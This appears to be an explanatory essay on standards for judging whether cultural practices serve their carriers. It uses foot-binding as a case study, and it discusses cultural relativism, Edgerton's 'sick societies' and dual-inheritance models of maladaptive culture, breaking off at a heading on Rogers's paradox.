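# How to judge whether a culture serves the people who carry it

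## What does it mean to say that a culture serves its people?

Culture consists of the beliefs, practices, values, skills, and works, such as songs and tools, that people acquire from one another rather than through their genes. Researchers who study how culture changes commonly define it as information that people pass on by "teaching, learning and imitation" (Colleran 2016, *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*).

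People often call cultures healthy, maladaptive, or misaligned with human interests. Each of these judgments depends on a standard for measuring how well a culture does, which people seldom state. Two people can agree on all the facts about a custom and still disagree about whether it serves those who practise it, because one judges it by how many children survive and the other by how the children feel.

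### How culture spreads

A cultural variant is one version of a belief or practice that people can pass on and that can become more or less common. Bowing and shaking hands are variants of greeting. A carrier is a person who holds a variant and can pass it on.

Researchers classify cultural transmission by who learns from whom. Vertical transmission runs from parents to children, such as when a girl learns her mother's language. Oblique transmission runs from other members of the older generation, such as when a pupil learns long division from a teacher. Horizontal transmission runs between peers, which is how most slang spreads. The route affects which habits can last. A habit that only parents pass on will die out if it leaves its carriers childless, but one that passes between classmates can survive even if its carriers never have children.

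A cultural variant can spread without making its carriers healthier or happier. It becomes more common if each carrier passes it, on average, to more than one new person before dying or giving it up. Teenagers, for example, learn to smoke from other teenagers, and the damage comes decades after they have taught their friends. Copying is still sensible most of the time. As Colleran explains, people who copy the successful or follow the majority avoid having to test everything for themselves, but the habit they copy may have had nothing to do with the success. Evolutionary theorists have modelled how variants that spread by copying can leave their carriers with fewer descendants.

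### What a verdict needs

So a practice can be popular without being good for people. To judge whether it is good for them, we have to choose what to measure, which people to consider, what to compare the practice with, and how long a period to cover.

Whether a culture serves its people can depend on what is measured, whose interests count, what the alternative is, and when the judgment is made, even if the facts stay the same. Suppose teenagers in one country spend their evenings cramming for a university entrance exam. One critic may judge the custom by its effect on sleep and another by its effect on later earnings. The pupils may lose while the tutors gain, and such conflicts are common. Cramming looks wasteful compared with a world in which nobody does it, but prudent compared with being the only pupil who doesn't. A verdict after one year may also differ from a verdict after twenty.

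Judging a whole culture is much harder than judging one practice. With a single practice, an observer can at least try to hold the rest of life fixed, but the parts of a culture depend on one another. A marriage custom, for example, may make sense only alongside a certain kind of farm work and a certain rule about where brides live. Comparison groups are also rare, though northern Taiwan came unusually close to supplying one. *Fertility and Women's Labour* (1994) describes two Chinese populations living side by side there, the Hokkien and the Hakka. Hokkien women bound their feet and never worked in the fields, while Hakka women left their feet unbound and farmed as men did. Even here two customs differ at once, so a difference in health or family size could come from either, or from something else in the two traditions. Judging Hokkien culture as a whole would also require deciding how much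 a good custom offsets a bad one.

There are five main kinds of standard for judging whether a culture serves its people. Genetic fitness is a carrier's expected contribution to later generations, usually counted in surviving descendants. Biologists call a cultural variant maladaptive if it lowers the carrier's fitness compared with an available alternative, which is not the same as calling it harmful. Subjective well-being is people's own reports of how well their lives are going and how they feel from day to day. Capability standards concern people's real opportunities to do or be something of value, such as to read or to move about freely. They are closely related to objective-list standards, which list goods that benefit people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Reflective endorsement is approval that people would still give if they were well informed, knew the alternatives and were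 free from pressure. Survival standards concern whether the group or its distinct way of life persists.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which argues that AI could erode human influence over the economy, the state and culture, uses a looser definition. It calls a social system aligned to the degree that it satisfies what humans want, "individually or collectively". But what people want individually can differ greatly from what they want collectively, as the history of foot-binding shows.

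### Why families bound their daughters' feet

Foot-binding was a custom of the Han Chinese majority. An adult, usually the mother, bent a young girl's smaller toes under the sole and wrapped the foot tightly, typically starting between the ages of five and eight. The severe form broke the arch over several years and permanently crippled the foot. A milder form folded only the toes, and a girl could later unbind her feet. Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips (2018), in *Economic correlates of footbinding*, analysed interviews with more than 7,500 elderly women from 12 inland provinces. About 87 percent of those with bound feet named their mother as the binder, and 24 percent recalled infections. In the data that covered mothers, girls whose mothers had bound feet had about six times the odds of being bound, other things equal. This may reflect vertical transmission of a skill as well as a belief,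 since some women had escaped binding because their mother had died or left and nobody else bound their feet properly.

The custom appeared around the Song dynasty (960–1279) and ended in the first half of the twentieth century. Estimates of how many women it affected before the late nineteenth century are partly guesswork, because official historians avoided the subject and elite men wrote most of the other records.

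The best-known explanation of why foot-binding persisted comes from Mackie (1996), whose *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* compared it with a severe form of female genital cutting. Mackie argues that foot-binding began as a way for emperors to guard their many consorts, spread downwards as families competed to marry daughters into higher ranks, and continued as a marriage convention after its original cause had gone. The convention can be modelled as a game between two families whose children might marry. If both favour natural feet, each gets a payoff of 2. If both favour binding, each gets 1, because the match goes ahead but the bride is lame. If they differ, there is no match and each gets 0. Both families would prefer natural feet, but a family that expects the other to insist on binding does better to bind. Mackie compares this to a theatre audience whose front row has stood up.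 Everyone behind has to stand to see, though they see no better than before, and anyone who sits down alone sees nothing.

Keeping a daughter's feet natural becomes a better choice as more families do it, because more sons will marry her. Mackie identifies two thresholds. The lower one, *k*, is the smallest group of families that would be better off keeping natural feet together than living under universal binding. The higher one, *t*, is the number of families keeping natural feet beyond which any family would prefer to do so on its own account. From 1874, reform societies asked members to pledge neither to bind their daughters' feet nor to let their sons marry women with bound feet. A pledge can bring a group to *k*, and persuading people that binding is harmful lowers both thresholds. Mackie writes that the temptation to break the pledge disappears at *k*, but on Mackie's own curves it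 lasts until *t*, because between the two a member still gains by quietly binding a daughter's feet. The family honour staked on a public pledge therefore helped hold members to it.

Footbinding ended quickly, which fits this account. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Beijing, the share of women with bound feet fell from 99 percent in 1889 to 94 percent in 1899 and to zero in 1919.

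In *Bound Feet, Young Hands* (2017), the anthropologists Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates instead tied foot-binding to girls' spinning, weaving and other handwork, which village households needed or sold. Bossen told CNN (2017) that the custom persisted because it made young girls sit still at a boring task for hours, and that it died out when factory cloth made their work worthless. An eighty-year-old woman they interviewed in 2008 gave both explanations. Her mother bound her feet in a buckwheat field, told her that nobody would want her with feet so big, made her walk home, and sat her down to spin.

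The survey evidence fits poorly with the marriage explanation. In *Marriage Mobility and Footbinding in Pre-1949 Rural China*, Brown, Bossen, Gates and colleagues (2012) found that 99 percent of the women they interviewed had married, although only 66 percent of those married by 1949 had ever had bound feet. Outside Sichuan province, bound feet gave women no consistent advantage in marrying into a wealthier household. Mackie's theory can partly account for this, because many of these women grew up when the custom was already failing, which is when the theory allows an unbound girl to marry. A convention also need not raise anyone's rank, just as nobody gets a better view when the whole audience stands. But the women clearly did not need bound feet to marry by then, and many of their mothers still bound their daughters' feet.

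The labour explanation has better support, but it also has a gap. Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips found that girls who did handwork for sale or exchange had about 1.6 times the odds of having their feet bound, after allowing for wealth, birth year and county. The link was robust in Sichuan but weaker in the other provinces, where it lost statistical significance when they re-estimated it on resampled data. Whether a girl had heard of a government ban made no difference. Yet among 137 spinners, those with bound feet produced about as much thread per day as those without. This counts against the old picture of the bound wife as idle. It also weakens the idea that binding was an effective way to make girls spin more, unless families bound the girls who would otherwise have left their work to play.

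The two explanations can both be right. Fan and Wu report in *The Shaping of a Gender Norm* that foot-binding grew where men had more chance of rising socially, which increased competition for husbands, and shrank where it meant losing more female labour. Marriage expectations could hold the custom in place while the local economy determined how much families lost by complying. It looks doubtful that pledge societies ended it in the villages, since Mackie himself notes that Gates's respondents almost never remembered hearing any campaign against it.

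### Where the standards part

Foot binding fails most clearly when judged by capabilities, or what people are able to do. *Consequences of foot binding among older women in Beijing, China* (Cummings et al., 1997) found that women over 70 whose feet had been bound had a higher risk of falling than other women that age, and more trouble squatting or getting up from a chair without help. How much women lost varied with how they lived. *Lifelong bound feet in China* (Qin, Pan et al.) compared 172 women with bound feet and 82 without in a remote county of Yunnan. Heel ultrasound showed osteoporosis in 96 percent of the first group and 63 percent of the second, but the two groups reported similar numbers of past fractures, perhaps because a lifetime of manual work had taught the women with bound feet to balance. Foot binding also fails by any objective list of goods that includes an intact body,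 whatever its effects on falls or fractures.

There is almost no evidence on well-being. Qin and colleagues also gave the women a standard health questionnaire and found no significant difference between the groups in physical functioning, vitality or general health. This is weak evidence that binding did little harm to quality of life, because the women had survived to at least 65 and had long since adapted, and the questionnaire measured health rather than satisfaction with life. Children suffered the most, with six to ten years of extreme pain by Mackie's account, and nobody surveyed them at the time. Anyone averaging well-being over a whole life would have to weigh those years against the later ones, and against whatever food a girl's earnings bought for her family. One woman in Hubei, for example, wove hemp bags that each sold for enough rice to feed a household of eight for ten days.

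Fitness depends almost entirely on the comparison. Mackie cites an estimate that perhaps 10 percent of girls did not survive the treatment. Let *d* be the share who die of binding, *b* the chance that a surviving girl with bound feet marries, and *u* the chance that an unbound girl marries. If marriages produce equal numbers of children either way, binding raises a daughter's expected descendants when

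(1 − *d*) × *b* > *u*.

In a village where no one will marry an unbound girl, *u* is near zero, and binding easily passes the test even if the death rate, *d*, is 10 percent. In the surveys of the early twentieth century, *u* was at least about 97 percent, even if every woman who never married was unbound. With that figure, binding clearly fails if *d* is 10 percent, and the result is uncertain if *d* is 1 percent. Compared with a village where everyone stops at once, binding fails at any death rate above zero. So binding could be adaptive for one family but maladaptive for all the families together. No one has a reliable figure for *d*, and the assumption of equal numbers of children is no better supported. Mackie asserts that binding damaged women's fertility but does not measure the effect. The Taiwanese study of Hokkien and Hakka women tested and rejected the idea that women's work lowered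 their fertility, but it did not settle whether binding itself did.

Foot-binding lasted for most of a thousand years and survived a Manchu ban in 1665, so it was very successful if we judge a practice by its own survival. It is less clear that it helped the people who practised it to survive. Some Chinese valued bound feet as a mark of difference from Mongols and other invaders, so the custom may have helped to maintain a group identity. But the Hakka kept an identity without it, and Han Chinese culture continued after binding stopped.

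Endorsement is the standard that gives the women themselves some say. When Gates's team asked 3,302 women in Sichuan how they had felt about having their feet bound, 44 percent said they had resisted, 20 percent said they had agreed, and 36 percent said they did not know. But the women were interviewed in the 1990s about events in early childhood, after decades in which the state had treated the custom as shameful, so their answers cannot show what adults thought in 1850. The mothers' conduct is no better guide, because a mother who bound her daughter's feet only because no one else would stop may have wanted everyone to stop. Mackie found a clear case of this in a 1980 survey of Somali university students, in which 60 percent of the women thought genital cutting should end but 66 percent planned it for their own daughters.

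Reflective endorsement also requires that people know of an alternative, which they may never see if every woman they know has bound feet. Much of that knowledge reached China from abroad. Missionaries founded the first society against foot-binding, and later foreign and Chinese reformers stressed to parents that the rest of the world did not bind girls' feet.

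## Can a culture be judged by outsiders at all?

The missionaries who campaigned against foot-binding judged another people's custom by standards they had brought with them. Many people feel that outsiders have no right to do this, and often call their view cultural relativism. But the name covers four separate claims, and people often defend one with evidence for another.

### Four claims with one name

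Descriptive relativism is the factual claim that societies disagree deeply about morals, and that these disagreements matter more than whatever they agree on. Methodological relativism is advice to anthropologists to suspend judgment while they study a people, so that they understand a custom before judging it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) defines metaethical relativism as the view that moral judgments are true or justified only relative to "the traditions, convictions, or practices of a group of persons", so "polygamy is wrong" might be true in one society and false in another. Normative relativism is the view that outsiders should not judge other societies, or at least should not interfere with them.

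Only normative relativism implies that the missionaries should have kept quiet, and it does not follow from any of the other claims. Deep disagreement between societies does not by itself establish how people should treat those they disagree with. An anthropologist who suspends judgement during fieldwork can still make a judgement afterwards.

Metaethical relativism, the view that moral truth varies between societies, still allows outsiders to judge a culture. In its more common form, a moral judgment is true or false by the standards of the person making it. A missionary who called foot-binding wrong would be saying something true if the missionary's own society condemned it. In a less common form, the judgment is true or false by the standards of the people being judged, so an outsider could still judge them but would have to learn their standards first. If moral truth varies in this way,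 "people ought to be tolerant" may also be false in some societies.

Much of the evidence about whether a culture serves its people does not depend on moral truth. For example, whether women with bound feet fell more often than other women is a factual question, with the same answer in Beijing and London. Relativism matters to the choice of standard and to how the harm of a fall should be weighed against the benefit of a good marriage.

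Descriptive relativism is also weaker than it looks. Versions of the Golden Rule appear in Confucian and Buddhist texts as well as Western ones. Families who bound their daughters' feet and families who did not may have wanted the same things for their daughters and differed only in what they had to do to get them. Relativists accept that some disagreements can be explained this way, but reply that others cannot, such as whether it is right to sacrifice one innocent person for the sake of a hundred others (Wong, 1998, *Descriptive relativism*).

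### From Boas to human rights

Early anthropologists mostly assumed that European values were superior. In the United States, the most influential challenge came from Franz Boas and his students, including Ruth Benedict, Margaret Mead and Melville Herskovits. Benedict's *Patterns of Culture* describes different cultures as "equally valid patterns of life", a phrase Lukes quotes in *Relativism*.

In 1947 a United Nations commission was preparing what became the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The American Anthropological Association's *Statement on Human Rights* (1947) asked how such a declaration could apply to all human beings and not merely express the values of Western Europe and America. Herskovits wrote the statement, in a personal capacity according to the association's *2020 Statement on Anthropology and Human Rights*, though the original names the association's executive board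 as its author.

The 1947 statement argues that individuals develop their personalities through their culture, so respect for individuals requires respect for cultures. It also argues that values are relative to the culture they come from, so a declaration built on one culture's moral code will fit the rest of humanity badly. Much of its force comes from colonial history, in which talk of the "white man's burden" helped Europeans and Americans exploit millions of people and deny them control of their own affairs.

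The statement's argument is weakest where it bases respect for cultural differences on the fact that "no technique of qualitatively evaluating cultures has been discovered". If nobody can measure the worth of cultures, nobody has shown that they deserve equal respect either. The statement also sets a worldwide standard of its own, that people are free only when they live as their society defines freedom. This standard doesn't help a woman whose society defines her freedom as obedience to her husband. When states oppress their citizens or conquer weaker peoples, the statement suggests appealing to their people's "underlying cultural values" against the government, which assumes that those values are kinder than the government.

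Several leading anthropologists soon broke with relativism, though most of their colleagues did not follow them. Robert Edgerton (2000) recalls in *Traditional Beliefs and Practices* that Alfred Kroeber claimed in 1948 that societies grew more "humane" as they progressed, and likened the influential people of "ancient and retarded cultures" to the mentally ill of modern ones. In rejecting relativism, Kroeber again ranked societies by their progress, a practice Boas's school had tried to end. George Peter Murdock, writing in 1965, called Herskovits's demand for equal respect "sentimental nonsense".

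The association changed its position in 1999, when its members voted to adopt the American Anthropological Association's *Declaration on Anthropology and Human Rights*, which takes the Universal Declaration as its baseline. It commits the association to "protest and oppose" whenever a society denies anyone, including its own members, the opportunity to realise their "capacity for culture". According to the association, human rights had become more prominent after the Cold War, and anthropologists had begun to campaign alongside vulnerable indigenous peoples. For those peoples, rights could be a defence against a state rather than a pretext for ruling them. The association still shares part of Herskovits's worry. In its 2020 statement, it describes earlier attempts to write down human rights as "culture-bound" and opposes any jurisdiction imposing its own interpretation on another.

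### The best case for relativism

The philosophical case for metaethical relativism starts from disagreements that neither facts nor logic seem able to settle. David Wong, for example, contrasts moralities centred on relationships with family and community with moralities centred on individual rights. Two people may agree about everything that will happen if a son leaves his ageing parents for a career abroad, reason equally well, and still disagree about whether he should go. Objectivists, who think that moral judgments are ordinarily true or false for everyone, reply that one side has usually made a mistake or given in to prejudice or self-interest. But they have to show what the mistake is, and they disagree about which universal principle would reveal it.

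Gilbert Harman bases his version on what it means to tell people what they ought to do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that "she ought to do this" implies that she has reasons capable of moving her to do it. Being rational is not enough to give people such reasons. They are likely to have them only if they have agreed with others, usually tacitly, on how to behave. So "she ought not to bind her daughter's feet" is valid only if the mother is party to an agreement that gives her a reason not to.

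This would explain why moral criticism so often fails to move people who share none of the critic's commitments. It also fits some experiments in which people are more likely to say that only one side of a moral dispute can be right if both sides come from the same culture. But many philosophers deny that duties depend on motives in this way. A man who feels no reason to stop beating his wife ought to stop anyway. The agreement may also reflect an imbalance of power, and people who accepted bad terms because they had no choice may have acted prudently without taking on any moral obligation.

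Wong's own theory, which he calls pluralistic relativism, avoids much of this trouble by limiting what can count as a true morality. On this theory, morality has two purposes, promoting cooperation and helping individuals to flourish, and human nature limits how it can achieve them. For instance, any adequate morality will include some form of reciprocity, because people are partly selfish and have to cooperate. Many moralities can meet these requirements while ranking shared values differently, and Wong thinks none is the single correct one. Outsiders can still criticise many practices. Foot-binding, for example, serves both purposes badly, since it crippled girls for a benefit that families could have had without it.

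### Tolerance, divided cultures and reformers

A demand that every society leave the others alone is itself a moral demand on all of them. The philosopher Bernard Williams made this objection in *Interlude*, a chapter published in 1972, to what he called vulgar relativism, the view that "right" can only mean "right for a given society" and that it is therefore wrong for outsiders to condemn or interfere. The "wrong" in that conclusion has to hold for everyone, which the premise rules out. Williams's example is human sacrifice among the Ashanti of West Africa. A vulgar relativist can claim at most that leaving the Ashanti alone was right for British society, which is not what the relativist meant and may not be true.

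Williams also thought it implausible that morality requires people to accept whatever they find abroad. Cortés's soldiers were horrified when they came upon the Aztec temples of sacrifice, which suggested to Williams that they saw the Aztecs as human beings. Even if the Spaniards had no right to be in Mexico, they did not have to accept the sacrifices, just as a burglar who finds the owner of the house trying to murder somebody does not have to stand by because he is trespassing. The example is awkward because the Spaniards went on to destroy the Aztec capital, and Williams concedes that outsiders' interference has often been more brutal than what they were trying to stop. That is a good reason for outsiders to hesitate, but it concerns cruelty and ignorance, so an objectivist can accept it as easily as a relativist.

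Relativists can still argue for tolerance by adding a premise. Wong once proposed that we should not interfere with people unless we could justify it to them if they were rational and well informed. If moral truth varies, an outsider will sometimes have no such justification. However, the argument depends mostly on this premise, which Wong derived from Kant, who rejected relativism. The premise also permits a good deal of interference. The pledge societies that opposed foot-binding, for example, could appeal to what parents already wanted for their daughters.

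Relativists also have to say whose standards count. In *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997), the philosopher Michele Moody-Adams argued against seeing cultures as self-contained wholes, each with a single moral code. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likens that view of cultures to a Mondrian painting, with its separate blocks of colour, and real cultures to an animated Jackson Pollock. A Catholic in a country that accepts abortion belongs to two groups with opposite standards, and she can't work out from relativism alone which to follow. A relativist can reply that each person's own standards count, but must then give up the idea of morality as something people share, which for many relativists was the main attraction.

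Reformers pose the hardest problem for relativism. If right means whatever a society accepts, then the first mother in a village who refused to bind her daughter's feet was wrong, and opposition to binding became right only once the society accepted it. Relativists have a good reply, which is that a society's deepest standards may condemn what most of its members do. American opponents of slavery, for example, could appeal to values that other Americans already held. But this reply doesn't help a reformer who rejects those deepest standards. Some relativists might say instead that the standards that count are those reasonable, well-informed members would accept, but then they have to explain why only members should have a say.

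### Judging a culture by its own standards

An outsider who wants to criticise a culture without imposing foreign values can look for standards that its members already hold. Nussbaum and Sen (1987), in *Internal Criticism and Indian Rationalist Traditions*, set out three requirements for such criticism. It must use resources from inside the culture. It must come from someone immersed in the way of life, who can feel the pull of its values as well as list them. It must also be genuinely critical, so that some traditional beliefs may fail the test. Outsiders can take part if they learn enough about the culture, and Nussbaum and Sen recommend studying its history and stories.

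They take the method from Aristotle, who compared ethics to medicine. A doctor who told an old woman that her crippling pain was what health really is would be wrong, because health has no meaning apart from the lives of the creatures who have it. But a doctor can also persuade a patient who feels well that she is ill, by appealing to an idea of health that they share. Aristotle approached the Greek love of honour in the same way. Greeks often said that honour was the main aim of life, yet they did not prize honour won by bad deeds. So they valued the excellent action that honour was supposed to mark more deeply than honour itself.

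The first difficulty is finding out what a culture's values are. Western and Indian scholars have often described Indian thought as essentially spiritual. Nussbaum and Sen point out that India also produced the decimal system, centuries of argument about the theory of knowledge, and the Carvaka school of atheists and materialists. The whole first chapter of a fourteenth-century survey of Indian philosophies is about that school. An outsider who defends "traditional Indian values" against science may therefore be taking sides in an old Indian argument.

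Internal criticism can work against a custom like foot-binding, because parents who wanted healthy, married daughters had their own reasons to welcome its end. It is harder when groups within a country disagree about which values are deepest, since choosing between them can look like one group imposing its values on another. Nussbaum and Sen admit that their procedure does not include toleration and would need it as an extra rule. They also admit that it presupposes a commitment to consistency, so a person who is content to hold contradictory values cannot be argued out of either.

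Internal criticism is most seriously limited when nearly everyone in a society agrees. Many societies have held that women are inferior. Sometimes the belief clashes with other local values, or gives way when people look more closely at women's lives, but Nussbaum and Sen accept that this need not happen. They reply that few cultures are isolated. Once people know that another society treats women as equals, that knowledge is part of their own culture too, and they may find the old exclusion harder to defend. This greatly extends what internal criticism can do, but if people learn about the alternatives and still believe that women count for less, it can go no further. Their agreement may itself be a product of deprivation, and anyone who still wants to object needs a standard from outside the culture.

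### Edgerton's sick societies

Edgerton looked for such a standard in *Sick Societies* (1992). He credited relativism with countering racism and thought its insistence on respect had done more good for human dignity than harm to science. But he disputed the assumption that any custom that lasts must do people some good. He chose ethnographies more or less at random and found that no more than a handful analysed the harm done by any belief or practice. Clyde Kluckhohn and Dorothea Leighton, for example, reported that belief in witches caused fear, violence and sometimes the suffering of innocent people among the Navaho. They still concluded that it kept "the core of the society solid", because it let people direct at witches the hostility they felt towards friends and relatives. Edgerton objects that they never asked why the Navaho needed witches for this when other societies had managed with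 less suffering. The objection is a good one, since a benefit does not justify a custom if a less harmful one would bring the same benefit.

*Sick Societies* gives three definitions of maladaptation. *Robert Edgerton's 'Sick Societies' (1992) Revisited* (Bertonneau, 2009), a sympathetic and openly partisan essay, quotes them in full. None of the definitions depends on how many descendants people leave, so Edgerton's term is broader than the biologist's "maladaptive".

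One definition concerns survival. It applies when a population or its culture dies out because some of its beliefs or institutions were inadequate or harmful. In Edgerton's clearest example, prophets in southern Africa persuaded many Xhosa in 1856–57 to kill their cattle and plant no crops. They expected a new age of plenty, but famine followed. War with the British and an epidemic of cattle disease had already weakened the Xhosa, but killing the herds and planting nothing would have starved any farming people.

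Another definition applies when enough members are so unhappy with their institutions that the society may not last. The Oneida Colony, a commune founded in New York State in 1848, practised group marriage and forbade lasting attachments, even between mothers and their children. Its leaders also controlled who could sleep with whom, and by 1879 the members had rebelled. Whether Oneida survived depends on what counts as the society. The marriage system ended, but the members turned the commune into a company, which later became famous for its cutlery. Williams had noticed the same ambiguity in Welsh nationalists who spoke as though the Welsh people would die out if they forgot their language.

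The remaining definition covers practices that damage people's bodies or minds so badly that they can no longer meet their own needs or keep their society going. Bertonneau applies it to Duddie's Branch, an isolated Kentucky hollow of 238 people whose children were always malnourished and who depended on government food. The effects of culture there are hard to separate from those of poverty and isolation.

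Kirkus Reviews (1992) praised the book's documentation but complained of circular reasoning in its account of why societies collapse. The survival definition risks this circularity. If the only evidence that a belief was harmful is that the society fell, then blaming the fall on the belief explains nothing. Edgerton's treatment of the Tasmanians comes close to this. He argues that they had simple tools, treated women harshly and raided constantly, and that their way of life could not withstand contact with outsiders. But colonists have destroyed many societies, and a people's defeat by invaders with guns is poor evidence about how well its customs had served it before they came. The 1947 statement makes the opposite mistake of treating survival as enough when it declares that all existing ways of life "meet the test of survival".

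The charge does not invalidate Edgerton's whole book. An observer can establish malnutrition or injury without waiting for a society to collapse, and Edgerton also recorded members of small societies who disliked their own customs. The larger problem is that his three formal definitions of maladaptation are too strict for the judgments he wants to make. Foot-binding would not count as maladaptive under any of them, because Chinese society outlasted it, discontent with it never threatened the social order, and women with bound feet went on spinning, farming and raising children. To call it maladaptive, Edgerton has to rely on a looser claim he makes elsewhere, that a practice can harm some members of a society while benefiting others.

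## What do evolutionary theorists mean by maladaptive culture?

Evolutionary theorists, unlike Edgerton, call a custom maladaptive only if it lowers its carriers' genetic fitness. A monk who vows lifelong celibacy may live a long and contented life, but by this definition his vow is maladaptive unless it helps his relatives raise more children.

### Why theorists start from genetic fitness

Theorists use this benchmark because natural selection produced the human capacity for culture. The genes that helped build brains capable of learning from other people presumably spread because their bearers left more descendants, so a culture that leaves people with fewer is puzzling. The anthropologist Alan Rogers (1988) sets out this reasoning in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, and its critics call it the argument from natural origins. If culturally acquired behaviour tended to reduce fitness, selection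 would have altered or destroyed the capacity for culture, so behaviour should tend to raise fitness whether people learn it or inherit it.

Dual inheritance theory, which treats genes and culture as two interacting systems of inheritance, keeps the benchmark but rejects the conclusion. Two of its founders, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson (1976), argue in *A Simple Dual Inheritance Model of the Conflict Between Social and Biological Evolution* that genes and culture can conflict because they are passed on differently. Two chromosomes in the same body reach the next generation in the same way, so whatever helps one helps the other. But people can teach their customs to strangers, and can keep teaching long after they stop having children, so the behaviour that wins the most pupils may not be the one that produces the most children. Boyd and Richerson model this as a game between genes and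 culture, in which each player's payoff is its own fitness. Evolution settles where neither can do better given what the other is doing, which is usually not the best point for the genes. They suggest celibate priesthoods as a possible case, since a priest can put the effort into winning followers that a father would put into raising children.

In the same paper, Boyd and Richerson argue that particular customs can be maladaptive, but that there is a limit. Because genes still influence how readily people take up culture, in these models culture as a whole cannot leave individuals with fewer descendants than they would have without it. They compare the capacity for culture to a single gene with several effects, some of them harmful, which lasts as long as the good effects outweigh the bad.

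### The price of cheap learning

Boyd and Richerson argue in *Culture, Adaptation, and Innateness* that selection did not give people minds that accept useful customs and reject harmful ones because such minds would have to know too much. Their main example is the kayak of the North American Arctic, which could weigh less than 15 kilograms and keep up a speed of 7 knots in rough, freezing seas. Someone left on an Arctic beach with driftwood and sealskins would almost certainly fail to build one, even after reading how to do it. A young Aleut could try one or two changes to his father's design, but after a few trials in changeable conditions he would still know little about whether they were improvements, so he does better to copy the boat almost exactly. If a few people in each generation make small improvements and the rest copy them, the result is a boat that nobody could have designed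 alone.

People who copy what they cannot test will also copy mistakes. Beliefs about whether witchcraft works, what causes malaria or whom to marry are even harder for one person to test than a boat. Boyd and Richerson compare the problem to taste. Disliking bitter food protects people from many poisons, but not all, and it would put people off acorns, which are edible once cooked or leached. To do much better, people would need something like a food chemist's laboratory on the tongue. Selection therefore produced rough guides that work on average, and Boyd and Richerson suggest that we may have to accept dangerous beliefs to get the rest of culture.

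Many evolutionary psychologists attribute maladaptive behaviour to changed surroundings rather than to culture. They hold that the human mind evolved to suit the conditions of the Pleistocene, the epoch that ended about 12,000 years ago, and is poorly suited to modern ones. Both explanations can be true, but they predict different patterns. If changed surroundings are the cause, maladaptive behaviour should be concentrated where change has been quick. If copying is the cause, some should appear in every society, including among foragers living much as their ancestors did. The harmful customs Edgerton found in small societies would support Boyd and Richerson's explanation if they reduced the number of descendants people left, but he did not measure that.

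### How a costly trait can spread

A simplified model shows how a maladaptive variant can become more common. Suppose a trait cuts its carriers' fertility by a share *s* but makes them more influential as teachers by a share *t*. It might be a devotion to scholarship that leaves little time for a family. Children get a share *a* of what they learn from teachers and the rest from their parents. While the trait is rare, and if people without it pass on their own habits to one person each, a carrier passes the trait on to an average of

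(1 − *a*)(1 − *s*) + *a*(1 + *t*)

people in the next generation. The first part counts the carrier's own children and the second counts pupils. The trait spreads if the total is more than 1, which simplifies to

*a*(*s* + *t*) > *s*.

If carriers of the trait have a fifth fewer children (*s* = 0.2) and 80 percent more influence (*t* = 0.8), the trait spreads whenever *a* is above 0.2. When 30 percent of learning comes from teachers, the total is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 1.8 = 1.1, so the trait becomes about 10 percent more common each generation. When only 10 percent does, the total is 0.9 and the trait dies out.

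A trait that leaves its carriers with fewer descendants can spread only if it makes up the loss by attracting learners. Learning from people other than parents is not enough by itself. If *t* is zero, the condition becomes *as* > *s*, which is impossible because *a* cannot be more than 1. Teachers would then only slow the trait's decline.

The advantage in teaching is also relative. As the trait spreads, carriers increasingly compete for pupils with other carriers. If the calculation continues beyond the point where the trait is rare, with the same *s* and *t* and an *a* of 0.3, the trait levels off at 62.5 percent of the population. If *a* is above 0.36, it takes over completely. Everyone then has a fifth fewer children and nobody has more influence than anyone else, much like Mackie's standing audience.

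The numbers are invented, and the model only illustrates the kind of reasoning that Boyd and Richerson (1985) developed in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process*, using methods from population biology. Their own models are richer and include cases in which learners favour common variants or copy successful people. Rogers pointed out that their case against the argument from natural origins relied on models in which genes and culture evolve independently. The illustration shares this weakness because it holds *a* fixed. If heeding teachers consistently left children with fewer descendants, selection could favour children who heeded them less. In Joseph Walker's interview *Robert Boyd & Peter Richerson*, Richerson credits the biologist E. O. Wilson with this point, that culture creates selection for genes that steer it back towards raising genetic fitness. Such selection takes many generations,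 though, while a new custom can spread through a population in one.

### Two kinds of fitness

The scholarly trait does badly by one count and well by another. El Mouden, André and colleagues (2014), in *Cultural transmission and the evolution of human behaviour*, noted that researchers had no agreed way of defining fitness for culture, and proposed one based on the Price equation. This equation, named after the population geneticist George Price, describes change in any population whose members leave descendants:

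change in the average of *z* = cov(*w*, *z*)/*W* + E(*w* × Δ*z*)/*W*

Here *z* is how much of a trait an individual has, *w* is how many descendants the individual leaves, and *W* is the average of *w*. The first term is selection, which is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more descendants. The second term is the average of Δ*z*, the change in the trait between individuals and their descendants, with more weight given to individuals who leave more descendants.

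In the equation, *w* must count a person's children when we apply it to genes, and the people who learn from that person when we apply it to culture. The second count is called cultural fitness. In the example with *a* at 0.3, a carrier of the rare trait has a genetic fitness of 0.8 and a cultural fitness of 1.1, compared with 1 for everyone else. The selection term is negative if *w* counts children and positive if it counts learners, and "maladaptive" refers only to the count of children.

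Micheletti (2020), in *Modelling cultural selection on biological fitness*, warns against conflating two ways a custom may spread. Its carriers may have more children, who then take it up, or they may attract more learners. In the first case, people may learn partly from non-parents. As long as they do not choose whom to copy based on the custom itself, a cultural model will generally predict the same direction of change as a genetic one, though perhaps a different amount. Theorists usually attribute maladaptive culture to the second process, competition for learners.

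The second term matters more for culture than the example suggests, because people change what they learn. If one learner in ten drops the scholarly trait, the total falls from 1.1 to 0.99 and the trait slowly disappears, even though its carriers still attract more pupils than anyone else. Nettle, who also worked on the 2014 paper, argues in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* (2020) that culture is a system of inheritance only metaphorically or as an idealisation. Traditions that look well designed may owe more to biases in how people pass them on than to selection between variants. Cultural fitness is therefore much harder to measure than genetic fitness. A child inherits genes from two parents, but a woman may have learned her ideas about raising children from a dozen people and altered every one of those ideas.

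### Rogers's paradox

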